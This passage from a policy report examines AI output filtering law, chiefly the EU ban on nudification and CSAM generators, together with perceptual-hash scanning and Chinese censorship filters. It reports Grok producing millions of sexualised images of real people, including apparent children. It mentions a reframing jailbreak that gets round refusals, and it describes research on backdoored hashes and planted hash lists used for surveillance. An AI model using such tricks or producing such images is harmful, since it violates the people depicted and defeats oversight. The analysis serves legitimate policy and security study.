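An order against an encrypted service would also probably end up in court. The UK, unlike Russia, is still bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, so a company or a user could rely on *Podchasov*. The closest British parallel to that case arose under a different law, the Investigatory Powers Act, which the government reportedly used in early 2025 to order Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud backups. In response, Apple withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption option from British users.

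The legislation on children's phones that the government announced in September 2026 avoids some of these difficulties. A phone that blocks a nude picture without telling anyone doesn't need to break encryption or report a suspect. It still needs a classifier on the device, and if the phone applies the restrictions to everyone who hasn't proved their age, they will affect adults too.

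## What does the law now require AI providers to filter?

The most important new law on AI outputs is an EU ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce CSAM or non-consensual sexual images of real people. It regulates a product, whereas laws on scanning regulate what companies do with their users' messages. A company whose general image generator could foreseeably produce such images may offer it in the EU only with adequate safeguards, such as a filter. The law sets no numerical standard for how well a filter must work, and it gives users no remedy when a filter blocks a legitimate request.

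### Grok and the ban that followed

"Nudification" apps, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a realistic nude, had been spreading for years before the EU acted. In *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, Köver (2026) traces the ban to an initiative by members of the European Parliament, but thinks Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, attracted the most public attention.

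In late December 2025, X users began replying to other people's photos by asking Grok to undress the people in them, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

X first limited Grok's image generation on its social network to paying subscribers. In mid-January it announced that it would stop Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothes. By then the British regulator Ofcom and California's attorney general had opened investigations. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That law requires X to assess and reduce the risks of its service but doesn't ban tools that undress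 people in images.

Supporters of a ban called their proposal the "Grok amendment", according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). It became part of a larger package of changes to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Parliament approved the package on 16 June. *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) reported that day that Grok was still generating sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

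### What the ban covers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two entries to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. Article 5(1)(ba) covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. Article 5(1)(bb) covers systems that generate or alter CSAM, including wholly synthetic material.

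The rule on adults is fairly narrow. It leaves out cartoons, pictures of people who don't exist, and pictures that show a lot of skin but no intimate parts. It therefore probably would not have covered the fake pictures of Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in lingerie that Soares mentions, or many of the Grok pictures, since the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. Silvia Semenzin, a researcher on digital violence, told Soares that some Muslim women would experience a fake picture of themselves without a hijab as a serious violation, but the law does not treat it as intimate.

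Article 5(1a) then limits when a provider, the company that puts a system on the market, breaks the law. The simple case is a system whose intended purpose is to make the forbidden material, such as an app that advertises undressing people. Such an app is illegal however good its other safeguards are, unless it reliably collects the consent of the person in the picture. (Consent is no defence for CSAM.)

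The harder case is a general image generator or chatbot that somebody misuses. A regulator would have to establish all of the following:

1. The system's design, training or capabilities make the forbidden output reasonably foreseeable.
2. The output is reproducible, so it isn't just a freak result.
3. A user can get it without "significant technical modification" of the system.
4. The provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent the output and correct any misuse that people observe or report.

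Suppose Ben uploads a photo of Ana to a general image generator and asks for a nude version. The generator refuses, but it produces one whenever he describes the picture as a medical illustration. Ben can therefore reproduce the output without modifying anything. The provider's liability depends on whether its safeguards were adequate even though the trick worked, and on what the provider does once it learns of the trick.

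The ban also applies to "deployers" who use an AI system to make the forbidden material, but not to someone who gets such a picture by accident. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, writes that private individuals are covered too. This seems wrong in most cases, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. If Ben makes the picture at home for his own amusement, Ana would have to rely on criminal or privacy law instead.

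### What counts as an adequate safeguard

The details are in recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital can't override an article. It mentions these measures:

- cleaning the training data
- training the model to refuse
- designing prompts safely and controlling outputs
- checking users' prompts as they arrive
- classifying and filtering content
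- restricting how people may use the system
- detecting abuse
- letting people report misuse, and acting on the reports

The recital introduces the list with "could include", so nothing on it is compulsory. Sergey Lagodinsky, one of the MEPs who negotiated the package, told Soares that platforms would have to implement safeguards "including prompt-level filters". That goes further than the text, but he may be right in practice. Under the recital, safeguards are adequate if they both match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Köver notes that OpenAI and Google already block prompts that ask for a named or pictured person to appear naked. A hosted competitor with no filter would struggle to show that it matched the state of the art.

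The test leaves unclear how well a filter must work. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, while the recital accepts ones that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, which sounds easier to meet. Neither passage sets a threshold. If a filter stops 99.9% of forbidden requests, a popular service that receives 10,000 of them a day will still produce ten forbidden pictures a day, while a service that receives 100 will produce about one every ten days. The recital's reference to likelihood suggests that regulators should treat the two services alike, though the popular one does 100 times as much harm.

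An average can also hide a trick that works every time, such as Ben's medical illustration. The word "reproducible" seems to point regulators towards such tricks, which is sensible.

The state of the art also changes, so a filter that was adequate in December 2026 may be inadequate two years later because competitors have built better ones. By contrast, a company that matches photos against a hash list could in principle keep the same software for a decade. Small developers may worry that regulators will compare them with Google, although the recital also requires measures to be reasonable for the particular system.

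The law requires providers to anticipate foreseeable jailbreaks that don't involve significant technical changes, and to take corrective measures when somebody finds a new one. Not every successful jailbreak is a violation. Filters on hosted models keep failing under expert testing, so a law that required perfect filtering would have amounted to a ban on image generators.

A provider that has to prevent CSAM "demonstrably" also has to test whether its system will produce any, and if it does, the test itself creates illegal material. Recital 13 accepts testing for compliance with the ban as a legitimate reason to generate CSAM, but only where national law provides a "without right" defence. In *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, Radel-Cormann (2026) explains that EU law allows but does not require countries to provide this defence for medical, scientific or similar purposes. A company might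 therefore be able to run a test legally in one EU country but not in another.

### Models that anyone can download

The AI Act exempts free and open-source systems from many of its duties, but Alexandersson points out that the exemption doesn't apply to forbidden practices. The developer of an open-weight image generator (one whose parameters anyone can download) therefore needs reasonable safeguards too. Which safeguards are reasonable depends partly on how the developer released the model. A company can't be expected to correct misuse on thousands of computers it doesn't control, which is one reason filters on downloadable models are hard to enforce.

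Someone who removes the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the modified version as if it were a new system, according to Köver. Alexandersson gives the example of a LoRA, a small add-on file that changes what a model produces. A person who makes one for undressing people counts as a provider. It is less clear whether publishing a model's parameters without an app counts as offering an "AI system".

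The original developer's responsibility depends largely on what counts as a "significant technical modification". With some open image generators, the filter is a separate program that a user can switch off by changing one line of code. If that change is significant, the original developer is probably not responsible. If it isn't, the developer may have to build the safeguards into the model itself, for instance by leaving nude pictures out of the training data. Köver reports that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch warned that making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse would hamper research and strengthen the companies that already dominate the market.

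### A product rule compared with a detection order

The ban has some of the same aims as the EU's scanning proposals, but it works in another way.

| | Detection order (Commission proposal, 2022) | Ban on AI systems (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **What the law regulates** | What a service does with its users' messages | What a product can produce |
| **When the duty begins** | When a court or independent authority issues an order | When the provider offers the system in the EU |
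| **What the company must do** | Search for specified material | Prevent specified outputs, by means it chooses |
| **What happens to the user** | The company reports suspected material | Nothing, unless the company or another law provides for it |
| **Numerical limit on errors** | None | None |

This form avoids the main legal objection to compulsory scanning. An AI provider can comply without searching its users' messages to each other, and if it keeps nude pictures out of the training data, it may not need to look closely at requests. The European Union argues in recital 14 that the ban is a proportionate limit on free expression and business because it covers only realistic pictures of identifiable people who haven't consented. The argument is fairly strong for (ba), which takes away only the ability to make one kind of picture of somebody else.

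The difference may be smaller in practice, though. Recital 12 suggests that providers with control over a hosted system could also use "following and reporting methods for misuse cases", as long as they respect EU privacy law. "Following" presumably means tracking users who try to misuse the system. A company worried about being fined could log every suspicious request and review the accounts behind them, which would look much like surveillance of users without a court order.

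### Legitimate pictures that a filter may stop

Under Recital 12, the ban doesn't cover virtual clothes-fitting, medical simulations, artistic nudes that don't realistically depict an identifiable person, or ordinary edits to an existing nude picture, such as a new background. But the recital doesn't stop a company from blocking far more than the ban covers.

A company that runs a general image generator has good reasons to refuse all realistic nudity. Whether a realistic nude of an adult is legal depends on consent, which isn't visible in the picture. It also depends on whether the face belongs to a real person, and a filter can't recognise everyone in the world. Google's classifier had a similar problem with the two fathers' medical photos. Refusing all such images is the easiest solution, but an illustrator of a leaflet on breast cancer, or an artist painting an imaginary model, then loses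 a service that the law explicitly allows.

The penalties also encourage overblocking, because a provider risks a large fine for blocking too little but risks little for wrongful refusals. A company might use the word "reasonable" to resist a regulator who demanded an absurdly strict filter, but the illustrator can't rely on it. She would be better off if a platform had removed her finished picture, because the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons and handle complaints. Even the EU's interim regulation on scanning requires companies to keep errors as low as possible.

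This imbalance may be tolerable for nude images, because most people can do without an AI-generated nude and the harm to someone like Ana is serious. The same kind of law would cause more trouble if it covered medical or chemical information, where a refusal can deprive people of something they need.

### Guidelines that come after the ban

On the day the ban began to apply, the European Commission published draft guidelines on how to interpret it and invited comments until 8 January 2027 (*EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*). Providers therefore have to comply with the ban for at least five weeks before the guidelines are final. The final guidelines will have limited authority if they follow those on the AI Act's older prohibitions, which the Commission described as non-binding, leaving authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

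Critics had already complained that the rules were unclear. Sadia Berdaï, who heads the AI unit at Luxembourg's data protection authority, told Soares that the rules were "not a strict prohibition" because they depend on a system's purpose and use. Belén Luna Sanz, a campaigner for women's digital rights, objected that the law protects only victims who can be identified. Semenzin wanted the person who made the picture to have to prove consent, rather than the victim having to prove its absence. The law partly meets this demand by requiring services designed to make intimate pictures to be able to demonstrate consent, but it does not require this of general image generators.

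The vagueness avoids the problems of a fixed target, such as blocking 99% of a published set of test prompts. Such a target would encourage companies to train their filters on that set, and it would go out of date as soon as people found new tricks. But the guidelines could at least specify how to test, which results to record and how quickly to fix a reported weakness. Companies could also be asked to measure how many legitimate requests they refuse.

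### Fines and the people who impose them

The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined €7 billion. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies. A nudification business with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks a fine of at most €140,000. Regulators can also order a system off the market, which would hurt such a business more.

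This matters because small companies cause much of the damage. In *Targeted and Ignored*, a policy brief published in October, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) conclude that most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 MEPs and found 46 women, about one in six of the female MEPs, and four men. But these counts include pages that only link a politician's name to a nudification tool, as well as search results left over from removed sites. Eight MEPs, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual pictures that were still online.

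National authorities and the Commission's AI Office divide enforcement between them. The AI Office is solely responsible for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI embedded in very large platforms, so it would handle a new case against Grok on X. National authorities handle most of the rest, including the typical nudification app.

In June, Soares reported that only eight of the 27 EU countries had designated an authority to supervise AI products, and that even those authorities had limited powers until their parliaments passed national laws. Berdaï said her own office had the skills but not the legal authority. The situation had improved by late November, but Austria's Green party, Grüne (2026), said three countries still lacked a basis for enforcement. The Brussels Times identified them as Belgium, Austria and Croatia. Austria had missed its deadline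 for naming an authority by more than a year.

The Commission says individuals can also go directly to court without waiting for a regulator. It has asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to keep nudification apps off their services. This may be more effective than pursuing each app separately, because an offshore developer can ignore a fine more easily than it can do without the app stores.

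One day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too soon to judge the law, but the figure suggests that few of these businesses shut down voluntarily. The ban will therefore probably first affect large companies that already had filters.

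### Rules in other countries

Most other laws on sexual deepfakes apply to the person who makes or shares them, and none of the rules described here requires a filter on an AI model. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, compares several of these laws. In England and Wales it is a crime to intentionally create an intimate image of someone without consent. South Korea punishes creation with up to seven years in prison, and possessing or watching such images with up to three. The US and UK also require platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours, as Shultz and colleagues note.

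The UK has gone further by targeting the tools. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on new offences that cover nudification tools. The Online Safety Act did not clearly cover general chatbots that only talk to their users, because it was written for services where users share content or search the web. In February 2026 ministers announced that they would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots. In November 2025 the government had also proposed letting authorised testers check whether AI models can produce CSAM, which would give British testers a clearer legal position than many in the EU.

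The Online Safety Act requires services to have particular regard to users' freedom of expression and to let users complain if a service takes down lawful content. But these duties were designed for posts, and it's not obvious how they would apply to an answer that a chatbot withheld.

American states have concentrated on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content that could encourage suicide or self-harm. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to detect signs that a user is suicidal and refer the user to a crisis service.

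Neither state's law limits false alarms. They matter less in New York, because a mistaken referral adds a telephone number to a conversation that can then continue. California's rule could harm users more if a cautious company ends every conversation that mentions suicide, including one with someone grieving for a friend.

India's rules on synthetic content, in force since February 2026, are broader than the EU's ban. A service that lets users create such content must use reasonable technical measures, including automated tools, to stop them from making unlawful material. Unlawful material includes CSAM, non-consensual intimate images, forged documents, and deceptive depictions of real people or events. Lawful synthetic content needs a label. A filter can recognise a nude picture more reliably than it can tell a deceptive video of a politician from a satirical one, so wrongful blocks are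 likely to be more common and to affect political speech. The rules exempt routine good-faith editing but set no limit on how much lawful material a filter may block.

China's standard for generative AI allows a model to refuse no more than 5% of the test questions it should answer.

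## Can a filter mandated for one purpose be turned to another?

China's standard for generative AI lists pornography and "incitement to subvert state power" under the same heading, and a company can use one filter to check for both. Opponents of client-side scanning have warned about this kind of overlap since 2021. They expect a government with a scanner for abuse images to repurpose it sooner or later, using it to look for something else. Researchers have shown that this is technically possible, and companies and lawmakers have openly widened what scanners look for. There is much less evidence of anyone doing it secretly. An AI filter is easier to repurpose than a hash list, but it is also easier for outsiders to test.

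### Two premises and three routes

The argument holds only if changing the target takes little work once the mechanism exists and outsiders can't see the change. If a new target required a whole new system, the first scanner wouldn't make the second much more likely. Voters and courts could object to a change that everyone could see.

The first premise is plausible for scanning. Most of the work is getting the software onto phones, hiring reviewers and passing the law. After that, adding a target may require only a new entry on the list.

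Whether the second premise holds depends on how someone changes the filter's target. Adding an item to a secret list is easy to do and hard to see. Widening the legal category, for example to cover terrorist videos as well as abuse images, usually takes a public decision. But once a scanner is in place, companies can no longer object that such scanning is impossible. The detector itself can also have a hidden second function that recognises something its makers never mentioned.

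### A hash that also recognises a face

Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) built such a detector in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*. They imagined an attacker, such as an intelligence agency, who supplies the hashing software to messaging companies and sees the pictures it flags. The attacker has 100 photos of one person and wants people's phones to report new photos of that person.

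Jain and colleagues trained their model, like NeuralHash, to give similar hashes to edited copies of a picture. They also trained it to give similar hashes to different photos of a target. They built ten of these models, each for a different target, and ten ordinary ones for comparison. The table shows the median results.

| | Ordinary hash | Hash with hidden face recognition |
| --- | --- | --- |
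| New photos of the target that it flagged | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| New photos of other people that it matched to the same person | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Edited copies of listed images that it detected | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| False flags per million innocent images | 2,873 | 2,774 |

The altered hash performed its official task as well as the ordinary one. It also hadn't become a general face recogniser, a change an auditor might have noticed. When Jain and colleagues trained a single model to find all ten targets, it still flagged 51.3% of new photos of them.

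The hidden function does nothing until the list contains a hash close to those of the target's photos. Jain and colleagues averaged the hashes of the 100 photos, then altered an unrelated picture until its hash matched the average. They used pictures of dogs in place of illegal images. One altered picture was enough to activate the function. A curator who received a real abuse image altered in this way would not notice the alteration.

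The experiment's main weakness is its high rate of false flags. Jain and colleagues put the number of images sent through the main encrypted services at more than 4.5 billion a day, so 2,774 false flags per million would mean about 12 million a day. A real scanner would have to be much stricter. The hidden function still worked at the strictest threshold they tried, flagging 65.5% of the target's photos, but it might be easier to notice at that setting because it wrongly flagged dozens of other people's photos per million. Apple had measured only three false matches in 100 million photos. A reviewer checking false flags from a scanner as precise as Apple's might wonder why so many of them showed similar faces.

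Apple's threshold of 30 matches would have protected a friend who had two or three photos of the target, but it would have done little to protect a target who had 60 photos of himself, since a detector that catches 67% of them would probably find more than 30.

An auditor could detect the hidden function by running photos of the target through the scanner and seeing that it flagged most of them, but would first have to guess who the target was. Jain and colleagues don't claim that the function is undetectable.

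### Using other people's phones to watch a place

An attacker who can't change the hashing software may still be able to misuse the list. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (Hooda, Labunets and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who wants to watch a particular place, such as a room in an art gallery. If phones flag the photos that visitors already take there, and the attacker can see what is flagged, the effect is a bit like having a camera in the room.

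The attacker collects many photos of the place and computes their hashes. A clustering program then picks a smaller set of hashes that are close to those of as many photos as possible. The attacker alters illegal images until they have the chosen hashes and submits the altered images to the curator.

Hooda and colleagues tested whether a scanner meant to detect illegal images could be made to flag photos of particular places. They used Instagram photos of four tourist sites and their own footage of two rooms. The scanner's list had 100,000 hashes, with animal pictures standing in for illegal images. When they planted 5,000 hashes, or 5% of the list, the scanner flagged more than 40% of users' photos of the target places. Where the attacker could film the place beforehand, the rate was 72% with NeuralHash and 43% with PDQ. The rate fell when someone moved the furniture or changed the lighting.

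The number of planted hashes probably matters more than their share of the list. On a list of five million, roughly the size of NCMEC's, 5,000 would be 0.1%. But each planted hash requires a separate illegal image that a curator will accept, whereas Jain and colleagues needed one image per target. Police forces that seize large collections could supply 5,000 images without attracting much attention.

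Hooda and colleagues also made matching so loose that about 1% of innocent pictures matched, more than any large service could tolerate. They read Apple's design as requiring identical hashes, which would have made the attack much less effective. But strict matching also makes a scanner worse at finding the illegal images it is meant to detect. They estimate that tightening NeuralHash enough to prevent the surveillance would cut its detection of edited illegal images from 40% to 2%.

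### What has happened so far

PhotoDNA is the best evidence against the fear that a filter will be turned to another purpose. Companies have used it since 2009, largely to find child abuse images, and no well-documented case has come to light of a government secretly adding political pictures to a CSAM list. That record is reassuring, but it isn't conclusive. The lists are secret, and companies mostly run PhotoDNA on their own servers, where a reviewer can open a flagged picture and see that it shows a demonstration, not abuse.

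The history of filters being openly extended to new purposes is less reassuring. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes for terrorist content. Services now also use hash matching against non-consensual sexual images. The European Commission's 2022 proposal covered known images of child sexual abuse, but also new ones and the text of conversations.

These examples support a narrower claim than critics often make. Companies and lawmakers openly applied a familiar method to more kinds of material, and nobody secretly converted a child-safety system into a political one. They often had good reasons, and victims of non-consensual images are probably glad they did it. But the categories became harder to define. For example, a video of an attack may be propaganda when one user posts it and evidence of a war crime when another does.

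Scanning for politically sensitive text on people's own devices also has a precedent. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, cite a 2011 study of TOM-Skype, the main version of Skype in China, which filtered messages by keyword, mostly on the user's computer. The filter was a censorship tool from the start, so it shows that governments can get such software installed, but it doesn't show that child-safety software comes to be used for censorship.

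### What the safeguards can prove

Apple's two-country rule makes it harder for one government to add a picture, but it doesn't prove what the picture shows. Two friendly governments could also cooperate to add one.

Sarah Scheffler, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer proposed stronger checks in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (2023), which describes three cryptographic protocols that let the public verify some facts about a list without seeing it. In one, outside groups certify the list, and users can check that their phones use only that list. Another lets the operator prove that a particular lawful picture, such as a famous protest photo, is not on the list. The third guarantees that users eventually learn about false matches on their own pictures.

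An independent auditor with legal permission to see the images could go further and look at every one.

| Safeguard | What it can show | What could still get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Lists from several jurisdictions** | More than one organisation submitted the hash | Cooperating governments, or an altered illegal image that reaches both lists |
| **Certification by outside groups** | The groups approved the list that phones use | Altered illegal images that the groups approved in good faith |
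| **Proof that a picture is not listed** | The scanner isn't looking for that picture | Pictures that nobody asked about |
| **Notice of false matches** | A user's innocent picture matched | Any surveillance that takes place before the notice |
| **Audit of the images** | Every listed image appears to be illegal | A hidden function in the hashing software |

Notifying people of false matches is probably the most useful of these against the two attacks, because it doesn't require anyone to guess the target. If hundreds of gallery visitors learned that their holiday photos had matched a list of abuse images, some would surely complain. But the notice has to reach them even if the attacker controls the reviewers, so a cryptographic guarantee is better than a company's promise.

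None of these safeguards can stop a parliament from widening the category. Even if every entry on a list of terrorist images is properly certified, the list can still contain material that many people think should be legal.

### Rewriting the rules of an AI filter

An AI company that starts from written rules, as Anthropic does, can add "organising a strike" to the forbidden topics as easily as a new weapons risk and retrain the filter. It doesn't need a curator to approve an image or a second country to agree.

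The new target can also be much broader than an entry on a hash list. A filter trained to recognise criticism of a president can block a sentence that nobody has written before.

A government may find it harder to change the target of an AI filter secretly. Under the EU's ban on sexual deepfakes, each company writes and runs its own filter, so there is no shared list to tamper with. The government would have to involve employees at every company, any of whom could talk to a journalist. This doesn't help in a country where the government can simply order the change.

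### China's rules

China's rules for generative AI have included political control from the beginning. Its 2023 measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch. CEIAS, a Central European research institute, counted 611 registered generative AI services in November 2025. China's rules show in unusual detail how a government can specify a filter's target and keep changing it, although they are not an example of a safety filter that was later turned to political use.

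*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the Standardization Administration of China that took effect on 1 November 2025, lists 31 kinds of risk. Eight fall under violations of socialist values, including separatism, terrorism, pornography and harm to the national image. The last of the eight is any other content that laws and regulations prohibit, so the category can grow without anyone amending the standard.

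An appendix describes how to test a service:

- The company keeps a library of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it at least once a week.
- It writes at least 500 questions that the model must refuse, covering the political risks and discrimination.
- It writes at least 500 more that the model must not refuse, on subjects such as China's political system, history, culture and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health.
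- Testers draw at least 300 questions from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second.

With 300 questions from each set, the model could wrongly answer 15 and wrongly refuse 15. The keyword minimums for particular risks add up to only 2,500, so companies have to choose most of the 10,000 themselves, and a nervous company will presumably choose broadly.

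The appendix is officially "for reference". Earlier requirements, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, put the keyword library and question banks in the main text. The main text of the current standard still requires companies to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others, and to check what users type with keywords, classifiers or other means. If a model runs on the user's device, the company must update the keyword library whenever the device goes online. Keywords for a new political target could therefore reach people's phones in the same way as an updated hash list.

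The 5% limit restricts overblocking, which the European and American rules do not. A company can't pass by refusing every question about Chinese history. But the limit only makes it more likely that a user gets an answer, whether or not it is honest. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* reports that one Chinese model, when asked about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, described him as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Because the model didn't refuse, this answer would not count against the limit.

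### What Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the other five refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics, so general caution or weaker technology can't explain most of it.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the names of the cities and the government. The table shows how often four Chinese and four American models refused the requests in English.

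| Setting of the request | Chinese models | American models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **China** | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| **A foreign democracy** | 24.0% | 0% |
| **A fictional place** | 28.5% | 0.3% |

In one case, the Chinese model Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city. When Liu and colleagues changed the location to China, Kimi declined to help and pointed to official channels.

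The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse help with organising people than help with expressing an opinion, even when the request favoured the government. They refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise supporters of the government, compared with 23.6% of requests to express support. This gap is hard to explain as an ordinary safety rule, but it fits earlier findings that Chinese censors worry most about collective action. The models still refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anybody. In a separate test, three of the four models recognised 95% of such requests as not mobilising anyone, so they weren't mistaking criticism for mobilisation.

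Neither team proved that the government's rules caused the refusals. Amed and Knockel (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM*, warn that a model trained on censored text is more likely to agree with the state, even if nobody adds a filter. A model can also refuse because it lacks information. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports that Chinese companies' models refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about others, but some of the refusals it counted were responses claiming no knowledge of the person.

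Pan and Xu provide more direct evidence that companies use the same tools for different targets. They quote the regulator's account of a campaign between April and July 2025, in which companies improved their models' accuracy at blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content". Blocking both kinds of content was part of the same engineering task for those companies.

Some political limits may also spread without an order. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warns that products built on major models could spread some governments' restrictions on criticism. According to Fortune (2026), the Board's researchers, working from Australia, gave ten commercial models identical political prompts about five countries with restrictive speech laws and five more permissive ones. American models sometimes behaved as if the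 restrictive countries' laws applied to users elsewhere. A company might never have decided on such a rule, so testing the finished product may be the only way to discover it.

### What an outsider can learn by asking

Under Apple's design, Ana could not have found out whether a particular protest photo was on the list, because only Apple could detect a match. With a hosted AI filter, she can ask for a poem about the protest and see whether the request is blocked. She can then change one word and ask again, as Liu and colleagues did with the names of cities.

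In March 2025, Ablove and colleagues sent 80 sensitive questions to each of five Chinese services, asking each question five times in English and five times in each of two forms of written Chinese. They then inspected the data that came back to their computer. Of the 1,200 requests to each service, Baidu's chatbot blocked 504, Kimi 384 and DeepSeek 230.

The data also distinguished the filter's decisions from the effects of the model's own training, which a simple count of refusals can't do. When the researchers asked Qwen, Alibaba's model, who leads China, it wrote an ordinary answer naming Xi Jinping, and a separate filter then replaced the answer with a warning. Blocks on users' questions were very consistent, and every blocked question contained a combination of keywords that triggered the filter by itself, so the researchers could work out part of a secret keyword list. Blocks on answers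 were far less predictable. Of the 349 questions whose answers a service blocked, only 29 had their answers blocked all five times.

Asking many questions can also give a rough upper limit on how much a filter blocks. If Ana sends 300 varied questions about strikes and gets a proper answer to each, she can be about 95% confident that the refusal rate for questions like hers is below 1%. She would have to repeat the test after every update, and a company could still treat her account or country differently from others.

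She also has to read the answers, because a program that counts only outright refusals would miss deflections, such as recommending official channels. The models that Liu and colleagues tested deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese, compared with 2% in English.

As with the hidden face recogniser, she needs to know what to ask about. A filter trained to react to one dissident's name would pass every test that left the name out. She also can't find out by asking questions whether the company is answering her normally but secretly passing her name to the police.

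## How much depends on where the filter runs and who can read the conversation?

An AI company can pass Ana's name to the police only if its staff or software can read what she types and connect it with her account. Most hosted chatbots meet both conditions. Some newer services process conversations in sealed hardware that is meant to prevent the company from reading them. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can also run a downloaded model with no company involved.

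Two of the main objections to client-side scanning depend on where the scanner runs and who can read the messages. The privacy objection is that a scanner gives someone else access to messages that only the sender and recipient could read before. The removability objection is that the scanner runs on a device owned by the person it is supposed to catch, who may be able to disable it.

| Where the model runs | Does a filter give anyone new access to the conversation? | Can the user remove the filter? |
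| --- | --- | --- |
| **On the company's ordinary servers** | No | No |
| **In sealed hardware on a server** | Only if it reports what it finds | No |
| **On the user's phone, as part of a product** | Only if it reports what it finds | Sometimes, with effort |
| **On the user's own computer, from downloaded parameters** | No | Yes, usually with little effort |

### Hosted models and what the company keeps

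An ordinary hosted model has to process Ana's request to answer it, so a filter on the same servers doesn't need any data the company didn't already have. The privacy objection therefore applies to what the company does afterwards with the conversation and the filter's result, not to the check itself.

Companies keep consumer chats for quite different periods. The table draws on OpenAI's published rules, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

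| Company | Ordinary chats | Chats it may keep longer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **OpenAI** | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them | Those under a legal or de-identification exception |
| **Anthropic** | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them | Flagged chats for up to 2 years, and the classifier's scores for up to 7 |
| **Google** | 18 months, unless the user deletes them or picks another period | Chats that a human reviewer has read, for up to 3 years |

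Google keeps even "temporary" chats for 72 hours, and OpenAI may keep a copy of them for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Google's three-year retention rule for reviewed chats applies even if the user deletes them, although Google first disconnects them from the user's account.

Under Anthropic's rule, a false alarm can reduce a user's privacy as well as deny them an answer. If each mistaken refusal also counted as a flagged violation, someone who got two a year would have about four innocent conversations in long-term storage at any time, and might never learn of it.

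Many people seem not to know any of this. A 2024 study by Zhiping Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 chatbot users and found that mistaken ideas about how the systems worked limited their understanding of the privacy risks. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, argues that uncertainty harms users by leading some to censor themselves and others to reveal too much. The evidence is thin, and 19 interviews can't show how common each mistake is.

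People may also care less than specialists do about where a check takes place. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a German survey in which participants were largely indifferent between scanning on the device and scanning in the cloud. Participants were more receptive to scanning for serious crimes such as child abuse, but worried about misuse of the technology.

The law treats a stored chat as an ordinary record, whatever users expect. In December 2025, a federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations to the opposing side in a copyright case, according to the second part of the same study (Christakis, 2026). Almost none of the people who wrote them had anything to do with the dispute. Police can also ask a company to preserve a conversation before the user deletes it. Christakis expects them to try using "reverse-prompt" warrants to identify everyone who typed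 a particular request. A company can also report users to the police on its own initiative, as OpenAI does with some threats of violence.

None of these disclosures requires a filter, but a filter makes some of them easier. Its scores rank millions of conversations by how suspicious they look, and a company that stores the scores can search them later.

### Thirty days for business customers

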